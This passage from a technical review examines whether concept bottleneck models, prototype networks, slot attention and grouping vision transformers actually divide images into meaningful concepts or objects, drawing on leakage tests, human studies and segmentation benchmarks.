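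Tapli and colleagues fix this by putting a ReLU inside the concept layer, so that the two steps no longer merge. Their non-linear model scored 85.5% on ImageNet100 with sensible concepts and roughly 25 points less with random strings. This implies an accuracy of about 60% with meaningless concepts, when guessing would give 1%, so their claim that the ReLU forces predictions to "genuinely pass through the concept space" is too strong. The layer learns to predict the similarity that an image-text model computes between each image and each string. Even a nonsense string has some position in that model's space, so similarity to it still gives the classifier information about the image. Tapli and colleagues do say that their final models need further checks for leakage.

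Other tests use human-labelled concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels between images and retrains, so the labels carry no information about the image or its class. Any accuracy above chance must then come from leakage, meaning class information that the labels did not supply. Label-free CBM leaked strongly, while the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) takes the concepts least related to the class and tests whether a classifier does better with the model's scores for them than with their true values.

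If a model predicts the class well but gets many concepts wrong, it can't be using those concepts as their names imply, and no special test is needed to show this. On Shapes3d, a dataset of simple rendered shapes, *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) reports that label-free CBM had an F1 score of 0.96 for the class but only 0.57 for the concepts.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Human labels don't solve the problem either. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify the species in each CUB photograph using only the concepts annotators had recorded for it. The best classifier reached 37.5% accuracy, yet papers routinely report more than 70% for concept bottleneck models.

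A model could legitimately exceed this figure, because a single annotator labelled each photograph and made mistakes, and a model may detect differences that a yes-or-no label misses. But the gap is more worrying given how CUB is usually prepared. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same labels, by majority vote. If most crows are labelled as having black wings, every photograph of a crow gets that label, even when the wings are out of view. These labels agree with the annotators' on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A model that matches them 95% of the time must therefore be inferring many concepts from the species, although a bottleneck is meant to infer the species from the concepts.

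Saralajew and colleagues then varied how much of the image each concept score could depend on. They trained the concept units without a class loss and measured how well a linear classifier could predict the species from the scores.

| Largest area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
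| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the species information in the scores seems to come from outside the small patch that shows the attribute, although the networks may also differ in other ways. Adding a class loss to the 33-pixel model made its scores better at predicting species (accuracy rose to 55.0%) but worse at identifying the attributes they are named after (concept accuracy fell to 70.6%).

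These networks were all CNNs. A standard ViT can't limit a score to a small patch in the same way, because attention mixes information from the whole image into every token from the first layer. By the last layer, the token for a wing patch may contain a lot of information about the head.

### Does the score depend on the right part?

Even a concept score computed from a small patch can come from a patch that doesn't show the relevant body part. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the 33-pixel model on the species-wide labels, the strongest evidence was near the right part in 80% of cases for head concepts, but only 18% for body concepts. The model mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head. If all tanagers have the label "black wings", a model can predict that label by recognising a tanager's head. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts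 and 46% for body concepts.

A more direct test is to hide the relevant part of the image and measure how the concept's score changes. Saralajew and colleagues did this with CEM, which represents each concept as a vector and passes the vectors to the classifier. Blurring the relevant part lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice as much as blurring a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and the concept scores would not have shown why.

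Yan and colleagues ran a similar check on ViTs. They centred a 90-by-90-pixel window on the peak of each concept's heatmap and counted a hit if the window touched the correct part. The window covers about 16% of the image, so this is a lenient test.

| Hits (%) | PACO-LVIS | Pascal-Part | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 55.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 |
| CEM | 52.7 | 56.2 | 47.2 |
| EA-CBM without its region losses | 39.9 | 35.6 | 17.8 |
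| EA-CBM | 83.2 | 89.7 | 98.4 |

CEM was the study's second-best model at predicting which concepts are present in PACO-LVIS images, but it still missed the right part nearly half the time. In one photograph, it correctly predicted a cat's leg, but the evidence for that prediction peaked on the background.

### Training on regions, and other remedies

EA-CBM's improvement comes from three loss terms that use outlines of the parts during training. Each concept has a map with one value per patch, and the map's average is the concept's score. The first term matches the features inside an outline to the right concept. The second rewards high map values inside the outline and low ones outside. For the third, Yan and colleagues disturb either the named part or another part of similar size, and reward a larger drop in the concept's score when the named part is disturbed.

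Annotating a small share of the images can be enough. With concept labels and outlines for only 5% of the training images, EA-CBM still had more hits than any of the twelve earlier models on each of the six datasets that have part locations.

The second loss term trains the maps directly, so good maps alone are weak evidence that a concept's score depends on the part it names. A separate removal test gives stronger evidence. Removing the named part lowered the score by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, while removing another part lowered it by at most 0.21. The scores therefore depend clearly on the named part in some datasets, but only slightly in at least one.

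A unit could also reliably locate the right part of an image but misidentify what is there, such as the colour of a wing. On CUB, EA-CBM's hit rate was 98.4%, but its average precision at predicting the concepts was only 32.1%, which was still the best of any model in the study. Noisy labels probably account for some of the low precision.

Other remedies are cheaper:

- **Fewer concepts per decision.** *VLG-CBM* (2024) limits the classifier to about five concepts, few enough for a person to read. Random concepts then do much worse, because a handful of arbitrary scores can't reconstruct the image vector. The limit also costs accuracy, and it doesn't ground the concepts that remain: in Yan and colleagues' test, VLG-CBM had 22.4% hits on CUB.
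- **A few human labels.** *Concepts Worth Having* combines CLIP's guesses with labels for 340 images, less than 1% of the Shapes3d training set. The F1 score for concepts rose to 0.89, compared with 0.57 for label-free CBM and 0.77 for an ordinary bottleneck trained on equally few labels.
- **Concepts from the model itself.** *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) points out that a language model may list concepts the classifier can't learn or use, and extracts features that the classifier has already learned instead. The names then come last, so they need the same checks as the names of any SAE unit.

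A low leakage score doesn't prove that a remedy worked. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the class than their true values do in four designs. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 and CEM scored 0.098. The lowest score, 0.002, belonged to a model that predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concepts leaked almost nothing because the class prediction didn't use them.

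Saralajew and colleagues accept the argument of *In Defense of Information Leakage* that some leakage can be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. No set of 112 attributes captures everything that separates 200 species, so a strict bottleneck has to be less accurate. They ask only that researchers find out where a leaky model's extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

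### Prototypes instead of names

Prototype networks avoid the need for words. Training produces a set of vectors, each tied to a small piece of a training photograph, and the network compares new images with them. In a typical ViT version,

s_j = highest similarity between prototype j and any patch token

class score = Σ w_j s_j

Suppose an image matches three barn swallow prototypes (a tail, a throat and a wing) with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three tree swallow prototypes with similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. With equal weights, barn swallow scores higher, with 2.4 against 1.8 for tree swallow.

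*ProtoPFormer* (2022) adapts the idea to ViTs with two branches. One compares the CLS token with prototypes for the whole object, the other compares patch tokens with prototypes for parts, and both contribute to the decision. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) introduces ProtoViT and reports that it is more accurate than both the plain ViTs it builds on and other prototype models that use ViTs. The prototype layer therefore doesn't seem to reduce accuracy on tasks like identifying birds.

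It is less clear whether the prototypes mean anything. The ProtoViT paper concludes from its own analyses that they have "strong, consistent semantic meanings". But attention mixes information between tokens, so a tail patch could match a tail prototype partly because of the bird's head. Yan and colleagues' tests on CLIP suggest this is a real risk. ProtoCBM, which predicts named concepts from prototype matches, reached 85.6% accuracy on CUB, slightly above the linear probe, but its evidence touched the right part of the bird only 27.6% of the time.

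The similarity scores are also a problem, because two image pieces can be close together in the network's space but look quite different to a person. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister et al., 2021) tested this on two CNN-based prototype models by asking people to rate how similar each matched pair looked. For ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between human ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, close to zero. For ProtoPNet, the original "this looks like that" network, the relationship was not significant.

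### Do the explanations help people catch mistakes?

HIVE mainly tests how useful explanations are. Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited on Mechanical Turk, and compared the two prototype models with two kinds of heatmap. One kind came from GradCAM, which makes heatmaps after training, and the other from BagNet, a CNN designed to add up evidence from small patches. The researchers left out the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

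In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to choose the correct class. The table shows results for birds, and the last column covers only images that the model classified correctly.

| Method | Correct predictions that people accepted | Wrong predictions that people accepted | Right choice out of four |
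|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. The rate was lowest with ProtoPNet, at 54%, which is still too high for users to be a good safeguard against a model's errors. In the four-way task, participants did better with post-hoc heatmaps than with any of the three models that are interpretable by design. Their accuracy with ProtoTree was the closest to the 25% expected from guessing, although they did well when tested on a simple decision tree.

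Participants nevertheless said they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6 to 11 points more accurate, depending on the stakes. This preference may be a reason for caution, given how often the explanations led them to wrong answers.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people are unreliable at rating vague qualities on a fine scale, and that HIVE sorted the prototypes by class and hid their activation values, which isn't how the models reach a decision. The first point weakens the similarity ratings more than the error-spotting results. The second is fair, but Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because of what they saw in pilot studies. A full ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction includes ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights. If people can't use an explanation until someone simplifies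 it, that also counts against its interpretability.

The participants weren't bird experts, and none of the models was a ViT. ProtoViT's prototypes might do better, but its accuracy and the examples in its paper aren't enough to show that they do.

### What the constraint guarantees

A strict bottleneck with a linear last layer guarantees that each concept score contributes a known amount to the class score. In the tanager example, raising "black wings" from 0.2 to 1 adds exactly 1.6 to the tanager's score. No post-hoc explanation of an ordinary ViT offers this guarantee. CEM doesn't either, because its classifier uses more than the displayed scores.

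This guarantee covers only how much a unit counts, not what makes it respond, so it would hold even if the unit were named "yeoxs". The layers below the bottleneck are still an ordinary network whose units can mix concepts freely. B-cos layers could trace a concept score back to exact pixels, but a person would still have to judge whether those pixels show the concept.

This matters most when someone corrects the model's concept scores. If the "black wings" score measures how much the bird's head looks like a tanager's, the classifier has learned to use it as evidence about the head. It will use the score the same way after a birdwatcher has changed it based on the wings. Koh and colleagues saw a version of this in a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. When they trained it with too little weight on the concept loss, replacing its concept scores with the true values made its predictions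 slightly worse.

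## Do slots and grouping layers divide an image into objects?

Slots and grouping layers divide simple synthetic scenes into objects. In photographs, the division follows objects only roughly, and a vector that captures the right region can still represent its contents poorly. A slot is a vector reserved for one object. For a photograph of a zebra next to a lion, one slot should hold the zebra, another the lion, and perhaps a third the grass. Unlike a concept bottleneck, a slot model needs no list of names. Grouping layers are meant to produce a similar division by merging tokens inside the ViT.

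### How slots compete for patches

Most slot models use a module called *slot attention*, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. The slots start as random draws from a single learned distribution, so none of them is reserved for a particular kind of object. The module then repeats three steps, usually three times:

1. It scores how well each image token p matches each slot s, using a dot product of learned linear maps of the two, M_ps = k(x_p) · q(s) / √D, where D is the length of the mapped vectors.
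2. It turns the scores into shares with a softmax over the slots, a_ps = exp(M_ps) / Σᵣ exp(M_pr), where r runs over all slots.
3. It averages the tokens, weighted by each slot's shares, and uses the result to update that slot through a small recurrent network.

Ordinary attention applies the softmax over the tokens, so every slot could attend to the zebra and none to the grass. If the softmax is applied over the slots instead, the slots' shares of each token add up to 1, so one slot's share can grow only if the others' combined share shrinks.

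Suppose two tokens come from a zebra and one from grass. Slot A starts at (0.6, 0.4) and slot B at (0.4, 0.6). To simplify the arithmetic, this example omits the learned maps and the division by √D, and each slot becomes the weighted average of its tokens. The table shows slot A's share of each token, and slot B gets the rest.

| Round | Zebra token (3, 0) | Zebra token (2, 1) | Grass token (0, 3) | Slot A after the round |
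|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.35 | (1.96, 1.04) |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.14 | (2.35, 0.65) |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.01 | (2.53, 0.47) |

At first, slot A scores only slightly higher than the other slots on the zebra tokens. Each round moves it closer to those tokens, which raises its score on them in the next round. This closely resembles k-means clustering, with slots as the cluster centres.

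To train the module without labels, Locatello and colleagues added a decoder that draws each slot separately, along with a mask showing where it belongs, and combines the drawings into one image. The training loss is the difference between this image and the original. On CLEVR6, a dataset of plain rendered solids, the masks scored 98.8 on the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how accurately pairs of pixels are placed in the same group or in different groups. A score of 0 is chance level, and 100 is a perfect division.

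### From rendered shapes to photographs

Slot attention failed on more realistic images. On MOVi-C, which shows scanned 3D objects on detailed backgrounds, it did no better than cutting every image into the same regular blocks. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) suggests that training a model to reconstruct pixels mostly rewards it for getting colours right, which separates objects only if each has its own colour.

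The paper's model, DINOSAUR, reconstructs the patch features of a frozen DINO ViT instead:

loss = ‖y − h‖²

where h holds the ViT's features and y is what the decoder rebuilds from the slots. DINO's features are fairly uniform within an object, so one slot can describe a whole zebra cheaply, even if its pixels alternate between black and white.

*MUFASA* (2026) compares slot models on COCO. Its main score is *mean best overlap* (mBO), the average IoU between each true region and the mask that best matches it. A region can be a single object or all objects of one class together. FG-ARI is the adjusted Rand index computed without background pixels.

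| Model | mBO, single objects | mBO, classes | FG-ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention (2020) | 17.2 | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| DINOSAUR (2022) | 31.6 | 39.7 | 34.1 |
| SPOT (2024) | 34.7 | 44.3 | 37.8 |
| SPOT-M (2026) | 34.8 | 45.5 | 35.6 |

SPOT adds a round of self-training to DINOSAUR's approach, and SPOT-M, the model from *MUFASA*, also feeds the slots from the ViT's last four layers instead of only the last. FT-DINOSAUR, from *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2024), reaches an mBO of 36.3 and an FG-ARI of 48.8, but it builds on the stronger DINOv2. Two masks of equal size have an IoU of 0.35 when they share about half their area, so even the best of these models outline a typical COCO object poorly. On PASCAL VOC, where many photographs have one large object, SPOT-M scores 51.3.

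A model can also improve on one measure without improving on the other. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) reports an FG-ARI on COCO 6.14 points higher than the best earlier model it compares against. But FG-ARI ignores the background, so a mask can spill far over an object's edge without lowering the score. It also favours masks that are too large. In *When Slots Compete*, Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) raised their FG-ARI on one dataset from 32 to 64 by merging slots, but left the measure out of their results because they consider it misleading.

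### How much comes from the pretrained features?

DINOSAUR's success depends heavily on the features it reconstructs. When it reconstructed pixels instead, even with a pretrained DINO encoder, the masks turned into stripes. But a CNN encoder trained from scratch to reconstruct DINO features did about as well as the pretrained ViT. Features from three other self-supervised methods also worked as targets, but features from a supervised ViT-B gave a lower mBO on COCO (26.3, compared with 31.6 for DINO).

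Plain k-means clustering of DINO features scored an mBO of 38.5 on MOVi-C, close to DINOSAUR's 39.1. This fits the evidence that ordinary pretrained ViTs already encode which patches belong together. But DINOSAUR was much better at telling objects apart, with an FG-ARI of 68.6 against 48.9. Its mBO was also clearly higher on MOVi-E, which has up to 23 objects per scene (35.5 against 23.6), so the slots do help, mainly in crowded scenes.

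The original DINOSAUR keeps the ViT frozen, so the object structure is in a module on top and the ViT's own units don't change. Training a ViT from scratch with the slot objective collapsed, and when the researchers finetuned a pretrained one, the slots stopped focusing on objects. FT-DINOSAUR later made finetuning work, which improved results on all eight datasets tested. This is better evidence that a slot objective can reorganise a ViT, although FT-DINOSAUR still starts from self-supervised weights.

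### Too many slots or too few

A model with seven slots has to divide every photograph into at most seven regions, but no fixed number suits both a portrait of one zebra and a crowded street. With too few slots, DINOSAUR groups related objects together, and with too many it splits objects into parts. On COCO, 9 to 11 slots worked best for separating individual objects and 7 for separating classes.

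The decoder also affects what counts as one object. A transformer decoder, which rebuilds all patches jointly, tends to put several objects of the same class into one slot. An MLP decoder, which rebuilds each slot's contribution separately, separates them better, though its masks fit the objects less tightly. It is also closer to the decoders that the identifiability theorems for objects assume.

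Some models can't separate two zebras in the same image. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) gives the example of SlotMIM, which assigns each patch to one of 512 prototypes shared by all images. Patches from both zebras match the same prototype, so SlotMIM puts the two animals in one group.

Chatzisavvas and colleagues address splitting by merging slots whose attention maps overlap. If p and q are two slots' shares of each patch, the overlap is

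Σ pq / Σ (p + q − pq)

If the overlap exceeds a threshold estimated from the data, the method replaces the two slots with their average, weighted by how much of the image each slot covers. On PASCAL VOC, merging slots only after training raised DINOSAUR's mBO for single objects from 44.0 to 46.0, and merging them during training as well raised it to 47.8.

By this formula, two slots overlap most when each takes half of every zebra patch, which gives 0.25/0.75, or one third. If one slot takes the head and the other takes the body, their overlap is zero, so merging can't join the two pieces.

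Other methods vary the number of slots, so the fixed number is a fault of common designs rather than of slots in general. *QASA* (2026) selects slots for each image according to their quality. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) adds slots gradually during training and reports that this reduces splitting on COCO as well as in videos.

### Grouping tokens inside the backbone

Slot models usually divide the image after the ViT has processed it, whereas grouping ViTs divide it during processing, so their later layers work with segments instead of square patches. A grouping layer typically divides each token's membership among a smaller number of groups, then averages the tokens in each group to form the next layer's tokens.

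Stacking such layers produces a segmentation without a separate segmentation module. Suppose a patch on the zebra's head belongs 90% to one small segment and 10% to another. If the next layer assigns 80% of the first segment and 30% of the second to the zebra group, the patch belongs 75% to that group (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75). Repeating this calculation for every patch gives a mask for the zebra.

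Three designs train such groups in different ways:

- *GroupViT* (2022) learns from images and captions, without any outlines. To label a segment, it compares the group's vector with the text vectors of class names. This yields *semantic* segmentation, which labels regions by category, so it doesn't test whether two zebras get separate groups.
- CAST, from *Learning Hierarchical Image Segmentation For Recognition and By Recognition* (2022), learns fine and coarse segments from a recognition objective alone. It was more accurate at recognition than ViT-S and Swin-T, two standard transformers, with about 30% less computation.
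- The Native Segmentation Vision Transformer, by Brasó, Ošep and Leal-Taixé (2025) at NVIDIA, replaces the usual step that shrinks an image by the same factor everywhere with grouping that follows image boundaries. They report strong segmentation of new datasets without training on masks.

CAST's result suggests that grouping doesn't have to reduce accuracy. CAST also uses its segments to compute the prediction, whereas an attention map shows only one step of the computation. However, if tokens exchange information before they merge, a group that covers only the zebra can still contain information about the grass.

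CAST can also revise its segments for a single image by adjusting itself to strengthen its top prediction. In the published examples, this improved the segments and recognition. But if the top prediction were wrong, the same process could change the segments to match it.

### Have segmentation models made slots unnecessary?

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that general segmentation models already do most of what slots were meant to do. The paper tests SAM and HQES on synthetic scenes that neither model saw in training. On MOVi-E, SAM scored 69.7 mBO and HQES 63.8, compared with 29.9 for FT-DINOSAUR. HQES was trained on only 151,000 images, so the advantage doesn't require a huge dataset.

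They then used the masks for classification with a method called OCCAM, which cuts out each object, puts it on a grey background and encodes it separately. This isolates objects more strictly than slots do, because the grass around a zebra is removed before encoding and can't affect the zebra's vector. On Waterbirds, a test with misleading backgrounds, CLIP's accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 83.6% to 92.1% with FT-DINOSAUR's masks and to 96.0% with HQES's masks.

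However, these results use the correct label to choose which cut-out to classify. When OCCAM instead chose by how certain a set of classifiers was, accuracy with HQES masks fell to 86.8%. On ImageNet-9, another background test, it fell to 88.6%, below the 91.9% CLIP reached on the full images. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right object is still unsolved.

One reply is that the comparison mixes two goals, because segmentation models learn from masks while slot models have to discover objects without them. This difference hardly matters to someone who only needs good masks, but it matters more for whether an architecture can produce object structure by itself, since masks supply much of that structure. Rubinstein and colleagues respond that there is no good reason to insist on learning from unlabelled still images, especially as infants also use motion and depth.

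Slots that outline objects only roughly may still help a model reason about them. Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* They trained small transformers to answer questions about synthetic scenes, then tested them on combinations of properties that weren't in the training data, such as blue cubes after training on red cubes and blue spheres. Harder versions of the test left more combinations out of training. The table shows accuracy on CLEVRTex, one of the three datasets, with a two-layer transformer answering the questions.

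| What the transformer receives | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2's 256 patch tokens | 69.5% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 7 slots | 76.5% | 71.1% | 55.6% |
| 7 tokens from ordinary attention | 68.3% | 54.0% | 47.7% |
| 7 clusters from k-means | 53.0% | 49.7% | 46.9% |

Slots did better than the full set of patches while using about 1/55 as many numbers, and much better than k-means on the same features. So the benefit doesn't come only from DINOv2 or from having fewer tokens. But the slot models, unlike k-means, had trained on images from the same synthetic world.

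CLEVRTex was also the dataset most favourable to slots. On the other two, slots changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 points. With a five-layer transformer, slots scored 2.9 points lower than patches on the easy version of CLEVRTex, 3.0 points higher on the medium version and about the same on the hard one. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots help when data, variety or computation is limited, rather than that object structure improves reasoning in general.

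### Finding an object and describing it

A slot model can find a zebra's outline but lose the information that it is a zebra. Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) separated these two abilities in *Lost in the Slots*. They kept the masks from a slot model but replaced each slot's vector with the average of the frozen DINOv2 features inside its mask. They measured how often a linear classifier could identify the object and how well a language model could answer questions about the image, including those in MME, a set of perception questions with a maximum score of 2,000.

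| Source of the masks | Category correct, slot vector | Category correct, average of patches | MME, slot vector | MME, average of patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR with DINOv2, 7 slots | 62.8% | 62.8% | 1,510 | 1,537 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, 7 slots | 49.1% | 61.2% | 1,436 | 1,614 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, 144 slots | 68.9% | 77.7% | 1,453 | 1,600 |

With FT-DINOSAUR, simple averages identified categories much better than the slots did, and adding slots didn't close the gap. Dey and colleagues conclude that the slot encoding itself loses information. But finetuning may have caused some of the loss, because FT-DINOSAUR's slots come from a finetuned DINOv2 and the averages come from the original. The DINOSAUR results also suggest this, since its ViT stayed frozen and its slots identified categories as well as the averages did.

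The experiment also shows that dividing the image more accurately helps. Averages within FT-DINOSAUR's more accurate masks scored 1,614 on MME, compared with 1,537 for averages within DINOSAUR's masks. The full set of DINOv2 patches still did best, at 1,661, and its lead was much larger when the language model had to locate an object from a description. Slots did better in a few cases, such as a spatial test with the smallest language model.

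Dey and colleagues also argue that DINOv2's patches already divide images into objects better than slots do. On small objects, the probe that predicts whether two patches belong to the same object was right for 79.2% of pairs, compared with 69.8% for FT-DINOSAUR's slots. The slots did better on large objects (75.4% against 71.1%). The comparison gives the patches an advantage because the probe, unlike the slots, learned from labelled objects.

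Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, ran similar tests with language models and reached a more positive conclusion. Seven slots did almost as well as DINOv2's 196 patches on questions about whether an object is present (82.5% against 83.3%), but much worse on the broader questions of VQAv2 (66.2% against 74.9%).

Scores for finding objects did not reliably predict these results. Singh and colleagues therefore propose a measure that is zero if the answer is wrong and otherwise proportional to how well the slots that most influenced the answer cover the relevant objects. A model that correctly answers "zebra" based on a slot that covers mostly grass would score close to zero.

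A slot that passes this test may still not contain units a person could name. Clusters of DINOSAUR's slot vectors matched human categories less well than clusters of averaged ViT features, with a mean IoU of 13.4 compared with 21.1 to 24.0. DINOSAUR's MLP decoder starts with a linear step that could undo a rotation of the slot's numbers, so reconstruction doesn't favour storing separate properties in separate numbers.
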